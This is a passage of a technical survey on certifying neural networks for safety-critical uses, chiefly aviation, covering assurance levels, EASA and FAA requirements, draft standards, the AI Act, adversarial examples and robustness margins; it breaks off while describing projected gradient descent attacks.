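# Robustness and out-of-distribution detection as safety requirements for certifying neural networks

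## What certification asks for, and why neural networks are hard to certify

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies want to use neural networks to find runways in camera images, steer cars and read medical scans. In aviation and many other industries, an authority must first certify the product, which means formally accepting that it meets the applicable safety rules. Attempts to certify neural networks often involve robustness and out-of-distribution detection. A network is robust if small changes to an input do not spoil the output. Out-of-distribution detection is the ability to flag inputs unlike those the network learned from. Engineers turned to both because the usual certification methods work badly on learned components. Those methods are clearest in civil aviation, which has the most detailed rules.

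### From a hazard to an assurance level

Safety engineers analyze the aircraft before its software. They list the ways each function could fail, work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and set a tolerable rate for each failure based on its severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the severity classes and rates used in the United States. The rates are averages per flight hour over the whole life of all aircraft of a type. The last column gives the assurance level, a grade for how rigorously developers must build and check a component.

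| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
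| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the 1960s, when the British authority was preparing to certify Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. It then assumed that at most a hundred separate system failures could destroy an aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them. Each was allowed 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one occurrence in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA has kept the values because experience in service has been acceptable. It warns that calculating a probability of 10⁻⁹ does not by itself show compliance, and it requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

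The severity of a failure depends on the system's job as much as on its technology. If a camera system locates the runway incorrectly, it could cause a catastrophe when it is steering the aircraft onto the runway by itself, but might cause only a minor failure when it is advising a pilot who can see the runway.

Rates of this kind suit parts that wear out, such as valves and circuit boards, because engineers can measure how often they fail. A software mistake is present from the first flight and causes harm whenever the input that triggers it occurs, so safety analysts do not give software a failure rate. *AFE 87* (2020), a report by the research consortium AVSI, whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, explains that analysts instead assign each component a level from A to E, based on the failures it could contribute to and the redundancy around it. They then make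 what the report calls an implicit assumption that the work required at that level will keep design errors from causing those failures. The software's share of a 10⁻⁹ target therefore depends on the quality of a process, not on measurement.

### How ordinary software earns its level

For airborne software, the process follows the DO-178C standard. Engineers write requirements specific enough to test, then refine them into more detailed requirements and then into code. They record the links between these to provide traceability, which means a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any line of code back to its requirement. They also base the tests on the requirements, because a test written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code already does.

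Next the engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for the standard's previous edition, explains that they do this because tests based on requirements can show that software does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. If the tests have covered every requirement and some branch of the code has still never run, that branch may be a function nobody asked for, and someone has to account for it.

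Test coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough: A alone true, B alone true, and both false. Testing every combination would be stronger, but the number of tests doubles with each input, and Hayhurst and colleagues found airborne code with more than 36 conditions in a single decision. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while modified condition/decision coverage can be achieved with about 37 tests.

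### A function fitted to examples

A neural network has no such paper trail from requirement to code. It is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed operation to the sum. A network may have millions of weights, which are together written θ. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets their values. It compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the average error.

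*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) trained networks of this sort on 10,093 images of runways seen on approach, each labeled with the positions of the runway's four corners, and evaluated them on 1,261 more. The best network missed the corners by half a pixel on average, in crops of 224 by 224 pixels.

Testing a network on images that were not used to fit it (test data) guards against accepting one that has merely memorised its examples. But the error on those images is a fair estimate of the error in service only if future inputs come from the same probability distribution as the data already seen, the training distribution. This is usually called the closed-world assumption (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*).

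### Why the usual evidence loses its force

An engineer can require that a network place the runway's corners to within two pixels, but cannot specify in testable terms what makes a patch of pixels a runway. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that networks are often used because such a specification can't be written. In practice, the training data stand in for the missing specification. AVSI does not accept them as an adequate substitute, because a training set may be incomplete or unrepresentative and guarantees nothing about inputs it does not contain.

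Traceability is also hard to show for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a reviewer can read every weight in the file, but no individual weight implements a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study of neural networks in aviation as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The 2026 paper then treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic by design, which is too strong. A network whose weights stay fixed after training computes the same function every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. However, the evidence that those outputs are correct is statistical.

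Structural coverage fails as a test of neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of arithmetic, and every input goes through it. In the experiments of *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs ran every line. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that a single test case can yield 100% coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

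How much a test covers depends on what counts as exercising a neuron. *DeepXplore* counted a neuron only if its output exceeded 0.75 for at least one input, and by that measure the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons. That leaves testers with more neurons to cover, but it is doubtful that covering them leads to finding failures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images for one image classifier. It measured each set's coverage with a neuron measure modelled on the level-A criterion, then compared this with the share of images altered to fool the classifier. A useful measure should rise with that share, but the correlation was −0.54. The experiment was small and used only one network, though five other measures in the same study also showed no useful positive correlation.

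Coverage measures can expose an unwanted function in ordinary code because the function is often in a branch that the tests have not run. A neural network may have no such unused part, because the same weights that locate the runway in one image also produce the wrong answer in another.

Some networks avoid most of these problems. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compressed the decision tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems into networks. Each table is a complete specification, so they could check the networks against every entry. The networks in their best designs got at least 97% of the entries right, and a small extra table stored the correct answers for the rest. The combination therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point. Nobody has such a table for camera images, because the number of possible colour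 images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits.

Regulators have so far kept learned components to the lower levels. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted some into the ordinary process up to level C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator will not accept any at levels A and B at first. One early American case, a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, is at level D.

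### Two ways the assumption breaks

Someone can pick the input on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make the model fail, as opposed to one that arises by chance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known demonstration. They took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "panda" and shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. To a person the picture looks the same. The classifier's new answer was "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The recipe is one line long:

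x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the network's error on input x with correct answer y. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how changing each pixel would affect it. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by addition. Suppose a neuron sums n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size m. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, the sum moves by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move it by about ε·m·√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so the aligned changes move the sum nearly 400 times as far as random ones. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the attack made one type of network, which misreads about 1% of unaltered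 digits, misread 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Certification has to address this finding even if nobody would ever attack a landing camera, because it shows that a network can score well on test images and still fail on images nearly identical to them.

Weather can make a network fail without any attacker. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the training distribution produces. For a runway camera whose network learned only from clear daylight images, an image taken in fog is OOD. The runway has not moved and the correct output is the same, but the contrast that the network relied on is gone. Hodge and colleagues' examples of shifts away from the training distribution include fog heavier than the designers anticipated and a model trained on daytime images being used at night.

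A detector can lose accuracy even in light fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested an image-based drone detector in fog of increasing density. Its accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.545, with about a third of the drop occurring between clear air and the lightest fog. The detector missed drones rather than misplacing them, because its confidence fell below the threshold for reporting a detection. This kind of failure should also concern developers of landing aids, since an empty output looks the same whether nothing is there or fog has hidden it.

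### Three claims to examine

Engineers cannot make the closed-world assumption true everywhere, so they limit where it has to hold. They define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they designed the learned component to work. The ODD for a landing camera might specify daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. Inputs within the ODD can still be unfamiliar to the network. For example, the ODD may allow light fog that is missing from the training images.

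A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs and rejects any that fail. In the arrangement AVSI describes, the monitor then switches to a backup that developers can build and certify in the ordinary way. AVSI adds that developers must show the backup is good enough for every situation they anticipate, and that the backup's cost will also matter.

The developers put all this before the authority in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a neural network, the argument needs three claims to hold:

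1. Performance holds on familiar inputs. On inputs from the training distribution, the network errs no more often than a stated rate.
2. Small changes do not spoil it. Around an input that the network handles correctly, no change below a stated size makes the answer wrong.
3. The system catches unfamiliar inputs and deals with them. The monitor flags an input unlike the training data in time, and the fallback keeps the aircraft safe without the network.

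## How rules and standards state the robustness requirement

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, gives the most detailed list of what a company must show for these three claims in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance and is not binding by itself. It covers systems that assist a person (level 1) and systems that take some decisions or actions while a person supervises (level 2). These levels describe how much the system does by itself and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. EASA sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval, and under most of them sketches the evidence it expects to accept.

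EASA can make this guidance binding for a project through a special condition, a rule it writes when a design has features that existing specifications do not cover. It wrote one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022, after companies proposed building neural networks into their systems. The condition requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has handled early applications from several manufacturers and equipment suppliers this way.

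### What EASA asks an applicant to show

Under objective LM-02, the applicant must first write down which measures of robustness and stability it will use and what level of each is acceptable. EASA leaves the levels to the applicant because they generally depend on the use. It adds that the disturbances used to measure stability should be of a size representative of the ODD. For example, a company with a runway camera might specify that sensor noise as strong as the camera produces at dusk must not move any estimated runway corner by more than one pixel.

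LM-04 deals with performance on familiar inputs. The applicant must provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are statistical limits on how much worse the network may do in service than on the data already seen. EASA concedes that for large networks these bounds are often too loose to be useful unless the applicant collects an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests computing a bound from a large separate test set. Under LM-14, the applicant then verifies the bound on the test data. This is a real check if the applicant derived the bound from theory. If the applicant computed it from the same test set, the check adds nothing, and the applicant would need to hold back another set for verification.

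Two objectives concern stability. LM-11 requires the applicant to analyse whether the training procedure would produce a very different network if some training examples were replaced, a few were mislabelled or training started from different random weights. LM-12 requires the applicant to verify that the trained network remains stable under disturbances it will meet in operation, such as sensor noise. This verification must cover the whole ODD, including cases where one or more conditions take rare or extreme values.

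LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. EASA expects three groups of test cases:

- difficult conditions inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera
- OOD inputs
- "adversarial" cases, which do not come from the requirements but may still upset the network's behaviour

EASA suggests finding adversarial cases with an optimisation program that searches for inputs on which the network fails. The applicant can add these inputs to the training data and retrain. However, this means going back to an earlier step, which EASA warns may invalidate the test set and force the applicant to build a new independent one.

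The objectives also differ in how much of the ODD the tests must cover. Stability evidence must cover all of it. For ordinary performance evaluation, LM-16 mentions coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose an ODD has ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, and engineers split each into five bands. There are almost ten million combinations of bands, but only 1,125 pairs of bands from different parameters, and a single test image covers 45 of those pairs. A test set of manageable size can therefore cover every pair, but it could still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a low sun, a wet runway and thin fog.

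### Requirements for the whole domain, proofs for single inputs

Nobody can test every image that a camera might take within its ODD. Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify that a network is correct on every possible input. They therefore use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a given property.

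EASA calls formal methods a promising way to meet LM-13, but says that in the current state of research they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". A local proof covers the neighbourhood of one input. For example, it might show that no change below a certain size to a particular runway image can alter the network's answer. Proofs around a thousand test images would not cover the inputs that lie between those neighbourhoods.

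If Christensen and colleagues are right that tests are not enough, an applicant with a camera network cannot fully meet LM-12 while the proofs stay local. Their own solution relied on a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images. However, EASA's wording is less strict than their reading. EASA describes "verification cases" under LM-12 and test cases under LM-13, and treats proof as one option among several. On that reading, the applicant can satisfy both objectives with a sample if it persuades EASA that the sample represents the ODD well enough. This standard is easier to meet and leaves much more to the reviewers' judgement.

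### Tests on the deployed network, and monitoring in flight

Companies usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's smaller ones. The conversion may round the weights or change the arithmetic, which can shift the outputs slightly. EASA therefore wants the applicant to repeat the stability and robustness tests on the converted network, under objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10. For these repeat tests, EASA again lists difficult weather and OOD cases but leaves out adversarial ones. The omission is odd because rounding might cause errors on inputs that the original network only just gets right.

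Some of the evidence also has to be produced again when the ODD or the hardware changes. EASA gives the example of a company that wants to use a function EASA has approved for one airport at another. The applicant would have to address the objectives on generalisation, stability and robustness again, since the ODD has changed. If the company only moves the network to a new processor, the evidence about the trained network can still be used, but the tests on the converted network have to be repeated.

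EASA sets a group of monitoring objectives for unfamiliar inputs during operation. Under EXP-05, the system must be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Checking a range is simple. If the ODD requires five kilometres of visibility and a weather sensor reports three, the monitor can reject the input. A single image has no distribution, though, so the monitor must either judge how typical the image is or collect many images and look for a trend. Over the long run, EASA expects companies to look for trends by recording data from daily operation and checking whether the inputs have drifted from the original assumptions about the ODD.

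The system must also monitor its outputs (EXP-06) and its confidence in them (EXP-07). These checks matter for inputs that the ODD allows but the training data lack, such as the light fog in the earlier example, which would pass any check on visibility alone. But confidence is a weak safeguard by itself, since the network that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled was highly confident in its wrong answers. None of the monitoring objectives specifies what share of unfamiliar inputs a monitor must catch, or how quickly.

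### Turning the guidance into European rules

EASA is writing binding rules in two steps. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

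In *Navigating the Runway*, an article in a Halldale trade magazine, EASA said the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. The proposal also addresses how a system behaves when it receives data from outside its intended operational domain. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised the same problem in the article, warning that at the limits of that domain a system may stop giving answers or produce a made-up one without alerting the crew.

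The second proposal will connect this general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. This is a large job, since EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Progress on the first has been slow. Public comment closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) found that on 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments.

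EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also adds level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Monitoring matters more at this level because nobody in the cockpit can notice that the camera image is unusual.

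Robustness remains a matter for discussion between the authority and the company. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggested questions to ask applicants, including how they verify that their model performs at an appropriate level and has the necessary generalisation and robustness. EASA did not suggest numerical criteria for a good answer.

### The joint industry standard

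For ordinary software, EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, so a company can prepare largely the same evidence for both. Industry wants an equivalent for machine learning. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The document has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) listed the standard as an unpublished draft as of 2 October 2026. The committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

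The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to level C. According to the committee's presentation, companies must still do the usual hazard analysis and cannot use the standard if the result is higher than C. The standard might therefore cover an advisory runway camera, but would not cover one that steers the aircraft by itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

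The first edition also leaves out information security. A company could therefore follow the whole standard without considering anyone who tampers with the inputs, although it would still need adversarial test cases to meet EASA's LM-13. EUROCAE's separate report on security concerns is also in draft, with the same target date. There is disagreement about whether a safety analysis should consider attackers at all.

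EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA objects that it focuses too much on how companies develop a network and too little on evaluating the finished network. This objection has some force for robustness. Careful data collection and training make a fragile network less likely, but someone still has to test whether a particular network misreads a runway when there is a smudge on the lens.

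### The American case-by-case route

The FAA starts with individual projects and intends to write general standards later. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence it will accept and records the agreement in an issue paper, a document it uses for novel certification questions. The Collins cruise-altitude network went through this process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency plans to begin with low-risk functions and keep existing methods, adding new ones only where those are clearly insufficient. It expects existing methods to be insufficient for the network itself. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on its machine learning research, states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The search for replacements was still at an early stage when the roadmap came out, since the agency's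 slides on the roadmap list identifying assurance methods and evaluating how well they work as objectives (FAA, 2024).

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. Sensitivity, the change in the output when something disturbs the input, is the closest to robustness. Precision is how closely the outputs match the correct ones in the data, and expected error is a statistical measure of the error in use. Applicants must also quantify confidence in the output and show that their data cover all valid input values.

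For the sixth characteristic, behaviour, the FAA counts a model's output as intended if the input is inside the ODD and unintended if the input is outside it. If a network places the runway in a field on a clear day, that is still intended behaviour, and the failure has to be counted under precision or expected error. The classification therefore depends heavily on where the company draws the boundary of its ODD.

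The case-by-case approach has let the FAA learn from a real product without first settling every general question, but the next company may not know what the agency will accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want both authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses. They fear that companies will otherwise have to do the certification work twice, which could make machine learning too expensive to use. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill before the US Congress that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill is about air taxis and similar aircraft, but applicants with neural networks depend on the same process.

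### The AI Act, cars and medical devices

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 15 requires high-risk systems in any industry to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. One paragraph requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and another covers attacks, including adversarial examples. The same small change to an image is therefore a robustness problem if dirt on the lens causes it, but a cybersecurity problem if an attacker does. Article 15 reaches aviation through EASA, whose NPA 2025-07 responds to the part of the Act that contains the article.

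The Act gives no numbers and leaves the technical detail to European standards. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one written to support the law, are presumed to comply. The planned standard prEN 18229-2 is meant to cover accuracy and robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline for the whole programme and then expected to finish in early 2026.

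Europe has adopted the first part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, this part defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. Most of it surveys three families of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on disturbed inputs, formal methods supply proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. As of November 2025, Europe had not adopted the second part, which covers formal methods. A planned third part should cover adversarial robustness and shifts in the data.

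Carmakers have worked with a related idea for longer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a driving function that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. The usual fault analysis would miss this problem because no part has broken. Developers define acceptance criteria and search for the conditions that trigger such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles throughout its life cycle. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) surveys general methods for checking such systems during development and sets no mandatory requirements.

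In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software. It recommends that manufacturers show how a device performs across its intended patients, including relevant subgroups, and plan for changes in performance over time. Like EASA's concept paper, the guidance is not binding by itself.

The table compares the main texts. Its columns follow Tamponi and colleagues' distinction between what has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand.

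| Text | Robustness of what | Robustness to what | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | The network's outputs and performance | Sensor noise, adverse weather, OOD and adversarial test cases | Applicant defines it |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Performance of the learned component | Conditions in the system's requirements; information security is out of scope | Comes from the system's requirements |
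| FAA characteristics | Output of the deployed model | Input disturbances | Applicant writes a requirement |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Performance over the system's life | Errors, faults and inconsistencies; attacks in a separate paragraph | "Appropriate" |
| ISO/IEC 24029, part 1 | Level of performance | Any circumstances | None; an overview of methods |
| ISO 21448 | Safety of the driving function | Situations the function cannot handle, and foreseeable misuse | Developer defines acceptance criteria |
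| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safe behaviour of AI in the vehicle | Errors and shortcomings of the AI component | Comes from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| FDA draft guidance | Performance of the device | Differences between patients, and change over time | Depends on the device and its use |

### Who should set the threshold

Tamponi and colleagues argue that requirements like Article 15 are too vague for a company to know what it must demonstrate. They begin with the common idea that a system is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. To test this, someone has to know which changes count as small, which outputs matter and how much they may move. The answers depend on the system's purpose, its data and the kind of model it uses.

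They compare two medical studies to show how much the answers can differ. Both studies measured how well a neural network separated sick from healthy cases in medical images before and after a disturbance. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and used six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other looked for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing it on American ones. Both groups could fairly say they had tested robustness, but a hospital could learn very little about performance on one test from a good result on the other.

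The EU institutions have not agreed on how specific the standards should be. The European Commission has formally asked the standards bodies for concrete, verifiable specifications. It allows separate provisions for particular industries and wants companies to have a range of technical options. The Commission's research centre prefers a small number of general requirements that are clear enough to apply directly, with additions for particular industries only when strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards can be both general and clear enough to apply directly. They propose a general standard for shared terms, standards for each industry that list the relevant disturbances, and a public collection of methods that companies and standards bodies can update as the technology changes.

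There is a good case for letting the applicant set the threshold. An error of three pixels in locating a runway corner might be harmless when the aircraft is far away and the pilot is flying, but dangerous just before touchdown when the system is in control. A single limit for all landing cameras would be too strict for the first use or too loose for the second. EASA also holds that assurance effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. Tamponi and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that tolerances depend on the use and should be tighter where the risk is higher.

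A company could choose a metric on which its network happens to do well. EASA requires the metrics and acceptable levels to be in the planning documents, which makes it harder to pick them after seeing the results. But a reviewer still needs some basis for rejecting a level that is too low. Industry standards of the kind that Tamponi and colleagues want would help with part of this. EASA's paper already resembles such a standard, in that it names sensor noise, snow, fog, OOD inputs and adversarial cases. It is much easier to test against than Article 15, but it sets no numerical limit for any of these conditions.

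A number is hard to supply partly because the hazard analysis and the robustness test use different units. The hazard analysis gives a tolerable rate of failures per flight hour, while a robustness test gives the size of disturbance the network can withstand. EASA's learning objectives include no rule for converting one into the other. Suppose a company proves that its network is stable on its test images for changes as large as the one that made a network classify the panda as a gibbon. To work out how this affects the failure rate, the company would also need to know how often images in service are that close to the test images, and how often the network fails on the rest.

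## What a robustness margin is and which changes it covers

The second claim in the safety case is that no change smaller than a stated size will turn a correct answer from the network into a wrong one. Engineers often call that size the network's margin. They also use "margin" for two other quantities, and a network can have a large margin of one kind and almost none of another.

### Three quantities called a margin

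A classifier computes a score F_j(x) for every class j and answers with the class that scores highest. Call that class y. The output margin is its lead over the runner-up:

M(x) = F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x)

The robustness radius is a distance between inputs. It is the largest r for which every change δ smaller than r leaves the answer the same:

‖δ‖ < r implies f(x + δ) = f(x)

The bars stand for the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of altered pixels. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every value by 0.007, as in the panda attack, gives a size of 0.007 in ℓ∞, about 2.7 in ℓ2 and 50,176 in ℓ0. A radius can be interpreted only if the company also names the norm. Terminology also varies, and the review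 *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the first quantity the "class margin" and the second the "input margin".

The third quantity is the engineering tolerance, the gap between the network's error and the point where the error becomes dangerous. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) uses it to test a landing system at Airbus. A network finds the four corners of the runway in an image, and a geometric solver works out the aircraft's position from them. The paper treats a position error of 1,000 metres as the point where the error becomes dangerous. On unaltered images, the median error was about 201 metres with the standard solver, which leaves a tolerance of about 800 metres. That limit seems very generous for a landing aid, but the definition works with any limit.

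A regressor is a network that outputs numbers, such as a position. It has no runner-up class, so it has no output margin until someone decides how far the output may move. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) defines the radius as the largest input change that keeps the output within an acceptable distance of the original prediction. A classifier's radius is easy to define, but its mistakes can't be measured in metres, so an engineer has to assign a severity to each kind of mistake before the engineering tolerance has a value.

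| | Classifier | Position estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | Winning score minus the next best | None built in; the engineer chooses an allowed shift τ |
| Robustness radius | Largest input change that never alters the class | Largest input change that never moves the output by more than τ |
| Engineering tolerance | Highest acceptable cost minus the cost of the answer given | Dangerous error minus the actual error |

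The engineering tolerance should determine τ. Suppose a landing system can accept an error of two pixels in the position of a runway corner, and the network is already half a pixel off. The output may then shift by only another 1.5 pixels in the worst direction. If a company allowed a shift of two pixels, it could prove its network robust even though the total error could reach 2.5 pixels.

The tolerance may also need to be converted from aircraft positions, which the hazard analysis uses, to pixels, which the network uses. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for a system that estimates the position of a parked airliner from 23 points on its surface. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, calculated how strongly an error in each point affects the estimated position,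 then divided the acceptable position error among the points so that the permitted pixel errors were as large as possible.

### From output margin to robustness radius

Output margins are easy to compute because the network already produces every score. The radius is much harder to find because there are infinitely many input changes to consider. The Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, connects the two.

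Take the score difference between the chosen class y and a rival j, written g_j(x) = F_y(x) − F_j(x). If its Lipschitz constant is L, a change δ can lower the difference by at most L·‖δ‖:

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L·‖δ‖

The rival cannot overtake while the right-hand side is above zero, which is the case as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g_j(x)/L. If L holds for every rival, the closest one sets the limit:

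r(x) ≥ M(x) / L

With an output margin of 2.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the radius is at least 0.25. For a regressor, the same reasoning gives a radius of at least τ/L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the output itself.

Some authors put an extra √2 in the denominator. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) does this because its L applies to the whole list of scores, measured in ℓ2. One score can fall while another rises, so the difference between them can change up to √2 times as fast as the list. If the 10 in the example were this kind of constant, the guaranteed radius would be only 0.18.

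A large output margin does not by itself show that a network is robust. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 makes the output margin 100 times larger, but it does the same to the Lipschitz constant, so the radius does not change. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) warns that training a network to increase its output margin need not increase the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

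The formula's usefulness also depends on an accurate value of L, which nobody knows exactly for an ordinary network. The easy method is to multiply the constants of all the layers, but Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this overstated L by a factor of about 40 on an ordinary small network. Proving a useful radius requires better methods or a network designed for the purpose.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the answer is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a large radius, which guarantees that it is also wrong on all nearby images. They therefore recommend reporting robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change up to a given size.

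### What an attack can show

Most published robustness figures come from attacks, which search for small input changes that alter the network's answer. If an attack finds such a change of size 0.3, the radius is at most 0.3. If it finds none, the radius could still be 0.001, because a better search might have found something, so establishing a minimum radius requires a proof.

The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly applies the one-line formula of Goodfellow and colleagues in smaller steps. After each step, it reduces any pixel change that exceeds the size limit to that limit. PGD works well when the gradient points towards a mistake.

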